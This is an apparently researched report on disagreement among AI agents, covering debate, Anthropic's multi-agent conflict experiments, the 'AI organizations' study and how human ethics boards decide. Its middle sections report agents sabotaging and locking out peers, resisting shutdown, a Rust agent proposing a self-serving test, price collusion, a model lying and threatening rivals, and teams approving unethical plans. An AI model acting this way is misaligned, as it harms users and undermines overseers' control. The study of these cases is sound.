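A single model can provide some of the benefits expected of a debate, such as considering more of the people affected, without a second agent to argue with it. Cooper and Velásquez tested their narrative instructions on four models, each working alone, using 100 everyday dilemmas. When the models were simply asked to think step by step, 15 to 31 per cent of answers named at most one affected party, and 50 to 72 per cent mentioned no uncertainty. The narrative instructions reduced the first rate to between 0 and 1.2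 per cent and the second to between 0.8 and 24.5 per cent. A simpler request to explore every perspective in detail achieved much of the same improvement: at most 3 per cent of answers named only one party, and at most 14 per cent mentioned no uncertainty.

Asking several models separately, before any debate, can show that a case is contested, which a single answer cannot do. Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 339 of the 1,000 Reddit cases. After up to four rounds of discussion they still disagreed on 94, so a system that reported only the final result would have hidden 245 disputes from its operator. Most of those disputes ended with Claude adopting GPT's verdict, so the agreement is little evidence that the cases had become clearer.

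The case for debate is stronger when the goal is to find new options. Agents that could go beyond the closed list usually proposed other actions, and a moderator could often combine these into a plan that no agent had started with. But Cooper and Velásquez did not compare these plans with the best plan one model could write after listing the same people and objections, so even this advantage is unproven.

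For the monitoring agents, the results support a limited use of debate. The system could record each agent's verdict and reasons separately, keep the evidence in a fixed list, and let the agents discuss only how to improve the options. The system would then apply a rule chosen beforehand, or the nurse would decide after seeing the original verdicts. If there were no time for discussion, the nurse could decide from those verdicts and reasons alone.

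## Conflicts between agents in shared working environments

An agent with access to a shared computer can act without waiting for other agents to agree, whereas a language model that loses a debate can only repeat its verdict. The agent may not know that others are working there. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when the company staged such an encounter after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

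### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The agents had to rewrite the same server program, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers tested several Claude models this way, with 120 four-hour runs per model.

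With every model, the agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. The word "paranoid" in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* is only half right. The agents were wrong to assume hostility, since the others were following instructions, but the others really were undoing their work. Exchanging messages could have corrected the assumption of hostility, though it would not have settled which language to use.

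The instructions conflicted over a technical choice, not an ethical one, so the experiment is better evidence of how agents treat one another when their tasks conflict than of how they resolve moral disagreements. The conflict still raised the moral question of whether one agent should shut the others out. An agent running on a model called Mythos Preview considered doing so and described it as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

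Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Ending | Definition | Who gets their way |
|---|---|---|
| Force | An agent locks the others out | The agent that acts first or most effectively |
| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to continue | The agent that does not give up |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a resolution | Depends on the terms |
| Not settled | The conflict continues | Nobody |

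An agent that gives up because it does not want to harm its colleagues leaves the decision to one with fewer scruples, so passivity rewards persistence just as force does.

Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, or about 118 out of 120. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled. Anthropic says this happened because those models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Most conflicts between agents running on Opus 4.8 or either Mythos model ended within two hours.

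The Mythos 5 agents were not always peaceful, despite the 98 per cent figure. In some runs with both Mythos models, one agent won by force, then undid its actions and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can resort to force more quickly. A late truce is acceptable when the damage can be undone, as it often can with software. In the monitoring case, the compliance agent might lock out the patient's agent, warn the physician and then apologise, but the physician would still know what the patient had wanted to keep private.

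### Apologies, calls for a human and contests

Many of the truces came after the agents realised they had received conflicting instructions. They removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. Some left written apologies in the project's files. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. Whatever causes such an apology, it is useful because it tells the other agents what happened and gives them a reason to stop defending themselves.

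Asking for a human was sensible, since the agents had no authority to decide whose instructions should prevail, but they asked only after the sabotage had begun. A rule to stop work and call someone on first discovering another agent's conflicting changes could have reduced the damage. Anthropic does not report testing such a rule, so it is unknown whether the more aggressive models would have followed it.

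In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents organised a tournament instead. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the agents assigned to Go and TypeScript conceded the project to the one assigned to Rust. The agents thus resolved a conflict of goals by measuring performance, without needing a human to take part.

The choice of measurement was not neutral, however. The Rust agent proposed "an objective, verifiable criterion" while reasoning that Rust would probably win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", and in one record of its reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents could check the test results, but the results would not show why the Rust agent had suggested that test. A comparison of how easily the owner's staff could maintain the program might have favoured another language. Like strategic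 voting, this tactic exploits the procedure, but the agent influences the rule instead of misreporting its preferences.

The monitoring agents could do the same with medical records. Suppose the hospital has 100 similar earlier readings, and 20 of them preceded an emergency. The patient's agent could propose counting needless warnings, and warning every time would have produced 80. The compliance agent could propose counting missed emergencies, and staying silent would have missed 20. Both counts are correct, but neither determines how many needless warnings are acceptable to prevent one emergency. As with a voting rule, it is best for the agents to agree on that number before the monitoring starts.

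The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions, though the users had not agreed to a tournament. This may be tolerable for a software project whose owner can reverse the decision. But a patient's agent that conceded after losing a contest would give away the patient's confidentiality. Agents therefore need limits on what they may concede, as well as a fair way to compete.

A high rate of agreement can even be a bad sign. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods they had bought at the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. They avoided a price war at their customers' expense.

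### Teams that share a goal

Agents that work for the same client have less reason to fight and might catch one another's ethical mistakes. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study by Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a research training programme. They compared single agents with AI organizations running on the same model, defining an AI organization as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

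The study used 12 tasks. Ten were requests to a simulated consultancy, each inspired by conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views, and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

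Other language models scored the consultancy proposals for business value and for ethics, using principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The researchers measured the software results directly, for example by counting missed sepsis cases. With Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics, on average. Two of the paper's examples show how large the difference could be:

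| Task | Measure | Single agent | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a bank's lending profits | Business value (1–7) | 2 | 5.5 |
| | Ethics (1–7) | 7 | 2.5 |
| Recommend 50 news articles | Total views | 2.7 million | 4.1 million |
| | False articles | 20% | 88% |

The bank had observed that poorer households and some minority communities were especially profitable because they often extended loans or paid late fees. The single agent refused to help exploit them and instead proposed clearer loan terms and financial education. The organization proposed focusing on low-income postcodes and offering loans designed to prolong repayment.

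Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organizations on the seven-point ethics scale. Refusals received the highest ethics scores and were more common among single agents, but they explain only part of this gap. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the difference was still 2.27 points. They also had people rate 74 proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and organizations 0.38. The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the difference.

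### What happened to the agents that objected

Some agents in the consultancies raised ethical concerns, especially those with broad roles. Colleagues with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones, without debating the concerns or voting on them. These colleagues kept passing work to one another, which made the agent that wrote the final proposal less likely to refuse the client's request.

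When an agent works alone, its refusal to write a proposal is close to a veto, because nobody else can write it. In an organization, the same refusal removes only one contributor, so even a well-reasoned objection changes little unless the objector has the right to halt the action. A review body with the power to stop an action would be much harder to bypass.

The objections sometimes influenced the wording of the final proposal. In the lending case, the organization responded by adding a plan to document business reasons for its choices, which would help the bank defend itself against regulators. Other agents attached warnings to unethical strategies instead of rejecting them. A client who read such a proposal might take its cautious language as a sign that someone had dealt with the concerns.

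The software teams show that requiring a colleague's approval, which the colleague can refuse, is not enough either. In one run, an agent devised a strategy that maximised false news and sent it to the agent responsible for ranking articles. The second agent had developed a more balanced method, but it approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work if it passed. In the run with 88 per cent false articles, different agents had written the project's description, which committed it to minimising misinformation, and its code, which gave priority to articles that were more likely to be false.

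Shen and colleagues conclude that dividing up the work narrowed what each agent considered. They base this on reading transcripts and do not say how often agents bypassed an objector. The paper's introduction mentions experiments in which simple forms of review did not close the gap, but it gives no results for them. The consultancy tests never let an objector stop a proposal, so the idea that a veto would help is an inference. A veto could not help with a problem that nobody noticed, and it would let one overcautious agent block legitimate work.

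A right to halt other agents would not help the compliance agent in the monitoring case either. That agent objects to silence, and stopping the others would still leave the physician uninformed. It would need the power to act, for example by calling the nurse outside the treatment team. The other two agents should not be able to block that call, since both oppose an immediate warning.

Reorganising a team may do less than choosing a different model. Shen and colleagues tried 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various roles and lines of communication, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 made a large difference in two of three settings. The table shows how far organizations fell below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

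| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics scores of single agents and organizations equally, so the gap remained. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents also scored poorly on ethics, which left little room for organizations to do worse. Agents running on GPT-5-mini struggled even to send correctly formatted emails. These results show that teams do not always behave less ethically than single agents, and that testing a model alone does not reliably predict how a team built on it will behave.

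### Other experiments and unplanned encounters

Anthropic designed the conflict between the three software agents, helped run the study of AI organizations, and studied mainly its own models in both. It published results that reflect badly on those models, but other researchers might have chosen different tasks, measures and examples.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. These problems varied considerably between environments and between the models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Anthropic's fellowship programme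 supported the work.

The remedies varied too. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. Group orders went better when agents could not order until they had read their messages. But when Anthropic appointed one agent as chief executive of a team building a computer game, it made little difference to the work. A leader may help more when the main task is to divide a fixed budget than when the team also has to produce something good. For the monitor, requiring agents to read every objection before acting would take little effort, but it would not guarantee that they gave the objections any weight.

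A Carnegie Mellon University study suggests that better reasoning can reduce cooperation. According to CNews' *Чем лучше нейросети думают, тем меньше готовы сотрудничать* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play a game in which each player could keep 100 points or put them into a fund that doubled and then split equally among all players. A ChatGPT model without explicit reasoning contributed 96 per cent of the time, and one with reasoning 20 per cent. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka ‘bencil’ davranmayı öğreniyor* reports that prompting models to reflect morally also lowered cooperation, by 58 per cent, and that reasoning models reduced cooperation in mixed groups.

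This is consistent with the high rate of truces with Mythos 5. In a game with more than two players, each point a player contributes from its 100 returns less than a point to that player, so careful reasoning can make selfishness look better. In the software conflict, continued fighting could stop all three agents from finishing, so the same kind of reasoning could favour a truce. Monitoring agents could face either situation, depending on what their operators reward. An older study, covered in The Decoder's 2024 article *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds*, also found large differences between companies' models in a sharing game. It tested only groups of identical models, and developers have since replaced all the models it tested.

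Independent research also supports the finding that groups make poor use of a valuable minority view. Researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents tended to average their expert's opinion with everyone else's, even when they knew who the expert was. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that larger teams did this more. In a related Anthropic test, each agent in a group of four had some facts the others lacked, and the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

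When one agent objects, the others should check the evidence behind the objection rather than take it on trust. Anthropic had agents make routing decisions using four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

Evidence from unplanned encounters is scarcer. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* thread, describes one case. Agents working on mathematical problems were sometimes started by accident in the same workspace, where they shared files and usage limits. Many of them shut down the other agents and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly believed that an automatic safeguard was stopping them. The agents had no conflicting moral instructions, and the set-up error was enough to cause the conflict. Giving each agent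 a separate workspace would have prevented it.

Group loyalty can do harm as well. According to Infobae, the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research found that ethical concerns had rarely restrained the OpenAI agents that attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that some agents justified continuing on the grounds that their peers were taking part, and that there was no evidence that any of them had tried to report or stop the group. He cautions that agents probably found the group's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so those with stronger objections may never have joined the discussion.

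Anderson expects that training agents to handle one of these problems may worsen another. Agents that learn to defer to colleagues may join in their wrongdoing, while agents that learn to resist pressure may fight over their own goals. He cites a business simulation in which Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to protect the model from hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, when the company left out the training responsible.

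## Studies of how human ethics boards decide

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it starts. Most other countries call the equivalent body a research ethics committee. Unlike the agents that raised objections in the simulated consultancies, a review board can stop a project. Hospitals have a second kind of committee, which advises patients, families and staff who disagree about treatment. Researchers have observed both kinds of committee at work and compared their decisions.

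### Why research review arose

Ethics review of research developed in response to abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set standards for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Tuskegee that enrolled hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the infected men were not offered it until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. The National Research Act of 1974 made review boards a condition of federal funding for health research and set up a commission to identify ethical principles for such research.

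The commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979, and the Department of Health and Human Services reproduces it online in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report's three principles shaped the federal regulations at 45 CFR 46, whose core is called the Common Rule because many agencies share it.

| Principle | Meaning | What a review board must find |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Respect the choices of people who can decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot | Researchers will obtain and document informed consent, unless the rules allow a waiver |
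| Beneficence | Do no harm; maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms | Risks are minimised, and are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge expected |
| Justice | Distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly | The selection of subjects is equitable |

HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) adds requirements on safety monitoring, privacy and safeguards for vulnerable people. A study must meet every applicable requirement, so large benefits cannot make up for unfair selection of participants, unlike in the power-grid simulation, where scores were averaged. Boards weigh risks against benefits, but under the regulations they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. The criteria remain in force, and eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* shows the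 Justice Department's version as of July 2026.

Philosophers call this approach principlism. Principlists judge cases by a few general principles that people with different moral theories can accept. For example, a utilitarian and a defender of strict duties may both require informed consent but justify it differently. Tom Beauchamp, who helped draft the Belmont Report, and James Childress developed the approach in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). They listed four principles, separating the duty to avoid harm from the duty to do good.

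The main objection to principlism is that it does not specify which principle prevails when they conflict. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990) that the principles work as a checklist of things to consider, with no underlying theory to connect them. The Belmont Report acknowledges that its principles will not settle every dispute. Its example is research that exposes children to more than minimal risk without directly benefiting them. Beneficence counts against the research because of the risk to these children, and in favour of it because other children may benefit later.

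A single principle can also support opposite decisions. In the monitoring case, respect for persons, much like Scanlon's test, favours silence if the patient can still decide and a warning if not. The principle does not specify how certain the agents must be before they override a refusal.

### How a board reviews a study

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the diabetes monitor prevents emergencies. Under the Common Rule, the review would go through these stages:

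1. **Submission.** The researcher sends the board a protocol, which describes the study, and a consent form for the patients.
2. **Choice of review.** Some research is exempt, such as a survey that records no identities. One experienced member can handle an expedited review of listed kinds of minimal-risk research or a minor change to an approved study. Minimal risk means no more than people face in daily life or in routine examinations. Riskier studies go to the full board.
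3. **Meeting.** A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. More than half the members must attend, including a non-scientist. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but may not take part in the review.
4. **Vote.** The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it. Approval needs the votes of more than half the members present.
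5. **Continuing review.** The full board generally reviews the study again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. Researchers need approval for any change, except one that removes an immediate hazard to a subject.
6. **Suspension.** The board can suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm.

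The voting rule favours caution. A tie means the study is not approved, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. But only three members of a five-member board need to attend, so two votes can be enough to approve a study. Officials of the institution can block a study that the board has approved but cannot approve one that it has not. An expedited reviewer can approve a study but cannot reject it, because only the full board can do that.

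A board that rejects a study must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. Its minutes must record the votes, the basis for any changes it required and a summary of disputed issues. The regulations do not generally require a board to explain an approval, so it can approve a study without leaving much evidence of its reasoning.

### Hospital ethics committees

A hospital that used the monitor in ordinary care would usually not need a review board. The Belmont Report separates research, which aims to produce general knowledge, from practice, which aims to help a particular patient. Disputes over a patient's care may go to a hospital ethics committee. These committees became better known after the New Jersey Supreme Court recommended consulting one in the 1976 case of Karen Ann Quinlan, whose father wanted her taken off a ventilator.

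A patient, relative or member of staff can usually ask for a hospital ethics consultation. The consultants establish the medical facts, ask the parties what they want and why, and often bring them together before recommending a course of action. In a national survey published in 2007, Ellen Fox, Sarah Myers and Robert Pearlman found that 81 per cent of US general hospitals had an ethics consultation service. Small teams, rather than full committees, handled most consultations.

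The work of hospital ethics committees is closer to resolving disagreement between agents than research review is. A hospital committee usually starts with people who want different things, whereas a research review board tests one applicant's proposal against fixed criteria. The committee's advice is normally not binding, except in Texas. If a committee there agrees with a physician that life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate, the hospital may stop the treatment after a notice period unless another provider agrees to take the patient.

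In 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published a randomised trial of ethics consultation for 551 intensive-care patients at seven US hospitals. All the patients were at the centre of a treatment conflict that involved values. The researchers offered a consultation in half the cases, while the other patients received usual care. Death rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there. Of the clinicians, patients and relatives who took part in consultations and gave their views, 87 per cent found them helpful.

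The trial suggests that an advisory body can help people end a dispute sooner. But it does not show that their decisions were better, because a shorter stay is an improvement only if the patient would not have wanted more treatment. For the monitoring agents, the result supports having someone outside the dispute talk to all the parties, including the patient.

### The same study before different boards

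Research at several sites creates a natural test of consistency, because in the past each site's board often had to review the same protocol. Green, Lowery and colleagues described one such case in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They submitted an observational study to 43 boards in the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

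| Decision | Boards |
|---|---|
| Exempt from review | 1 |
| Expedited review | 10 |
| Full review | 31 |
| Rejected as too risky | 1 |

Obtaining the decisions took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. The boards disagreed more about how closely to examine the study than about whether it was acceptable, since only one rejected it. The rules allow some of this variation, because a board may use expedited review for a study that qualifies but does not have to.

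*Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two protocols through ethics boards at several sites. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, with a range of 0 to 139. Most of the changes the boards requested were to consent documents. The researchers obtained approval at the coordinating site first and sent it to the other boards with the protocol. They believed this reduced the number of changes. Some boards accepted the earlier decision without reviewing the study again. This saves work, but a board that follows an earlier decision adds little independent judgement, much like a language model that reads another model's verdict before giving its own.

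Boards sometimes treat the same study similarly. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 sites submitted the same study on improving care to their boards, which chose similar levels of review and took 14.3 days on average to approve it, with a standard deviation of 5.7 days. The sites took 45.1 days to submit the study and another 29.9 days to start it after approval, so the review took about a sixth of the total time. The researchers attributed the similarity to the nature of the study and the materials they gave each site.

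A systematic review by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) covered 43 empirical studies of US boards. It found plenty of evidence that boards varied in their procedures and decisions, but little evidence of how well they protected people. Comparisons of multi-site studies cannot provide that evidence, because they show that boards differ but not which of them was right.

In 2009, GAO came closer to a test with a right answer. Its investigators made up a medical device and submitted a protocol for it to three independent boards, meaning boards unconnected with any institution that conducts or sponsors research. One approved it, and GAO reports that this board later closed. Federal officials also registered a review board that the investigators had invented. The test showed that weak review could happen, but three boards are too few to show how common it was.

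### What members discuss

Lidz and colleagues (2012) observed 20 review panels at ten large medical institutions as they considered 104 protocols. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 per cent of cases. Half the reviews did not compare risks with benefits, although the regulations require boards to judge whether the risks are reasonable. For studies with more than minimal risk, 21 per cent of the reviews did not discuss ways to reduce that risk.

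One explanation is that consent forms are easier to correct than study designs. A member can suggest a clearer sentence without knowing much about the treatment, but reducing a risk may require specialist knowledge. Members who do not discuss risks in a meeting may still have considered them while reading the protocol and found nothing to dispute. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* similarly notes that a lack of discussion may simply mean that a proposal is straightforward.

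The same article warns that a few members often dominate the discussion because of their authority, expertise or personality. An attendance list can therefore show that a non-scientist was present, but not that they had any influence. The article suggests studying recordings or minutes and asking members whether they feel heard.

The sociologist Laura Stark observed the meetings of three boards and interviewed board chairs for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012). She found that boards relied on "local precedents", her term for their own past decisions about studies that seemed similar. For instance, a board that had once asked for a counsellor's telephone number on a questionnaire about depression might ask for one the next time. Precedents save time and help a board treat its own researchers alike. They also help explain why boards that apply the same regulations can reach different decisions,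 since each has a different history of cases.

Stark's explanation implies that a board can be consistent with itself and still disagree with others. The multi-site studies cannot detect this, because they compare different boards at about the same time. A researcher could test it by sending the same boards one protocol twice, a few years apart, and disguising it the second time so that nobody would recognise it. If each board repeated its earlier requests, precedent would explain the differences better than careless or random judgement.

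### Local judgement or arbitrary variation

Defenders of local review argue that some differences between boards are appropriate. HHS requires boards to be sensitive to community attitudes and to know their institution's resources and the applicable law. A study that is safe at a hospital with a large emergency department may be too risky at a small clinic, and a consent form that suits one community may confuse another.

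A second defence is that reasonable people can weigh the same risks and benefits differently. Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin argue along these lines in *Research Ethics Committees* (2004). They would reduce inconsistencies caused by carelessness, irrationality or conflicts of interest, but tolerate or even encourage some others. If a moral question has more than one reasonable answer, forcing all boards to agree would hide a real disagreement.

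Critics reply that subjects in the same study should not get different protection because of where they live. *The Ethics Police?*, which examines how boards see their own power, reports that researchers interviewed or surveyed in earlier work often complained that boards focused on unimportant details. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* attributes varying and sometimes unnecessary standards to unclear guidelines and fear of legal liability. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study delayed by six to eight months and reports concern that such delays cause researchers to lose the trust of communities.

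Local knowledge is a convincing defence of a board's decision only when the board can identify the local fact behind it. A shortage of emergency staff, for example, would justify an extra safeguard but not the rewording of a consent form that patients elsewhere had understood. There is evidence that boards concentrate on consent forms, but some of the changes they request may reflect local languages or laws. To tell which do, researchers would have to sort the changes by the reasons boards gave, and boards do not always record those reasons in enough detail.

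The second defence is harder to test. When two boards disagree about how much risk a volunteer may accept, it is possible that neither has made a mistake. But the subjects still need a decision, and reasonable disagreement gives an individual subject no reason to prefer the local board's answer. Requiring boards to publish their reasons would at least let people see whether the boards disagreed about values or one had missed a fact.

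### One board for many sites

US policy has moved towards having one board review a multi-site study for all its sites. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced this policy in 2016. In 2020, the Common Rule began to require it for research at more than one US institution, except where the law requires further review or a federal agency decides that a single board is unsuitable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has its own regulations for trials of drugs and medical devices, proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). A single-board rule was still listed as a potential rulemaking in July 2026, according to *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a summary of federal plans by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

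One reason for moving to a single review board is to save time. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* summarises another, which Jerry Menikoff gave in 2010. He argued that when many boards review one study, each may feel less responsible for it. A flaw could then survive because every board assumes that another will catch it.

Suppose a study runs at ten sites, and any board reviewing it has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious flaw. If each site had its own independent board, the flaw would go unnoticed at two sites on average. If a single board reviewed the study for every site, the average would also be two, but the flaw would go unnoticed at all ten sites a fifth of the time and at none otherwise. At least one of the ten boards would almost certainly find the flaw, but this would help the other sites only if that board warned them. If shared responsibility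 made each of the ten boards less careful, the single board could protect more people.

The evidence on whether central review is faster is incomplete. Todd Wagner and colleagues found in 2010 that sites using the National Cancer Institute's central board completed initial reviews about 34 days faster than sites using local review. The sites had chosen whether to join, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *A Blueprint for the Conduct of Large, Multisite Trials in Telemedicine* notes that a single board may speed up approval, but that researchers must first choose the board and persuade institutions to accept its decisions. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* estimates that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can delay a trial's first enrolment by up to 13 months. Because the estimate combines several causes, it does not show how much time changing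 boards would save.

Central review has also shifted more responsibility to independent boards. GAO found that their share of research on investigational drugs rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021, while mergers reduced the number of these boards. Some policymakers worry that a board paid for its reviews may approve studies too easily to attract more work. University boards have a different conflict of interest, because their institutions benefit from the research they review. Faster decisions are not evidence that either kind of board handles its conflict well, and GAO reports that institutions have no way to assess the outside boards they must rely on.

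### Whether boards prevent harm

Federal inspections mainly check whether boards follow the regulations. FDA and HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) share this work, and GAO compared their inspections from 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections completed | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Problems reported | Most serious class of violation in 4% | Non-compliance involving the board in 42% |

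In the last row, FDA's figure counts only the most serious violations, while OHRP's covers any formal finding of noncompliance. Two-thirds of OHRP's inspections also followed a complaint or another sign of trouble, so the row does not show that OHRP inspected worse boards. The most common problems in FDA's enforcement letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, both of which a board could correct without making better ethical decisions.

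*Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* surveyed 26 boards and gave them an average quality score of 150 out of 200, based on what the boards said about themselves. Respondents from 23 boards said their board assessed whether risks were reasonable in relation to benefits, but only nine said it assessed how researchers would keep data confidential, a gap that hospitals could fix. *Human Research Protections during Emergencies* found that research on faster boards for emergencies was limited and used inconsistent methods, so that research offers little guidance for procedures that have to decide within minutes.

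Measuring prevented harm is much harder. If a board rejects a dangerous study, nobody observes the injuries it would have caused. If subjects come to no harm in an approved study, the researchers, the sponsor or the staff who monitored safety may deserve the credit. A board that asked for many changes might have protected people well or received badly designed studies. Federal agencies considered a central database of medical problems suffered by research subjects, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that such varied data would support general conclusions.

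People can also disagree about whether a board made a mistake even when they know the study's results. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 US sites took part in SUPPORT, a trial that compared lower and higher oxygen levels for premature infants, both within professional guidelines. Infants who received less oxygen had lower rates of a potentially blinding eye disease but were more likely to die. In 2013, the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) concluded that the consent forms approved by the lead site's board had failed to describe foreseeable risks, including the possible difference in deaths. Bioethicists then published letters, some supporting OHRP and others defending the trial. OHRP suspended its enforcement action while it worked on guidance about which risks count as foreseeable.

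GAO lists several indirect measures, including peer audits of meetings, surveys of research subjects and mock protocols with known ethical problems. Mock protocols would test whether a board notices these problems, but would not measure how often they occur in real studies, how much harm results, or how much useful research a stricter board would delay. A fair assessment would also have to count that delay, since the Belmont Report treats the loss of substantial benefits from research as a moral concern.

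GAO recommended in 2023 that federal officials bring together experts to examine ways to measure ethics boards' effectiveness and adopt suitable ones. The officials held meetings in 2023 and 2024, and an advisory committee called for new tools and research funding. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS adopted no new measure.

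## Review bodies for agents compared with human ethics boards

Nobody has measured how much harm human ethics boards prevent, but several researchers have used them as a model for overseeing AI. The phrase "AI ethics board" can mean a committee of people that reviews AI projects, software that helps an ordinary ethics board, or a body that rules on what an agent may do. Only the third kind could settle the dispute between the monitoring agents. People have more experience with the first two, and some of their parts could be used in the third.

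### Committees of people that review AI projects

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) proposed a committee based mainly on the biosafety committees that oversee genetic engineering in laboratories. Biosafety rules sort organisms into four risk groups, and riskier experiments get closer review. Jordan sorted AI systems similarly, by how badly they could interfere with people's decisions or welfare and whether a remedy exists. A program that adjusts a game to its player belongs in group 1, and a self-replicating superintelligence belongs in group 4. Classroom demonstrations would need no review, while the riskiest projects would go to both a local and a federal committee.

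The groups are broad. Group 2 contains both autocorrect software that weakens people's grammar and diagnostic software that makes physicians worse at diagnosis when they work without it, although a missed diagnosis can do far more harm than a misspelt word.

The committee would have at least seven human members, including one from outside the institution. As AI grows more capable, one member would speak "for" it, the way veterinarians speak for laboratory animals. Jordan also expected AI systems to eventually help review AI research. The committee would assess the monitor before a trial, but it would not decide whether to warn a particular patient's physician.

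Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, written with the consultancy Accenture in 2019, leaves most of the design to each organisation. A committee's powers can range from giving advice to halting a product launch. The guide recommends settling some matters in advance, such as the quorum, whether any member has a veto, and whether members may publish a dissent. It also suggests protecting members from retaliation, for instance by keeping votes anonymous. When the guide appeared, no data or AI ethics committee had an established record of working well.

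Some human boards now routinely review AI projects. Slides from Emory IRB (2026), a university review board, describe a form that separates conventional machine learning from more advanced AI. Advanced projects get extra screening, and a human expert in AI advises the board if a study raises concerns that need specialised judgement. One example is a chatbot that gives participants unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis. The board reviews the study, not each answer the chatbot gives. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose a similar graded system for health care, in which the level of review depends on a project's maturity and potential effect on people.

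### Language models that assist ethics boards

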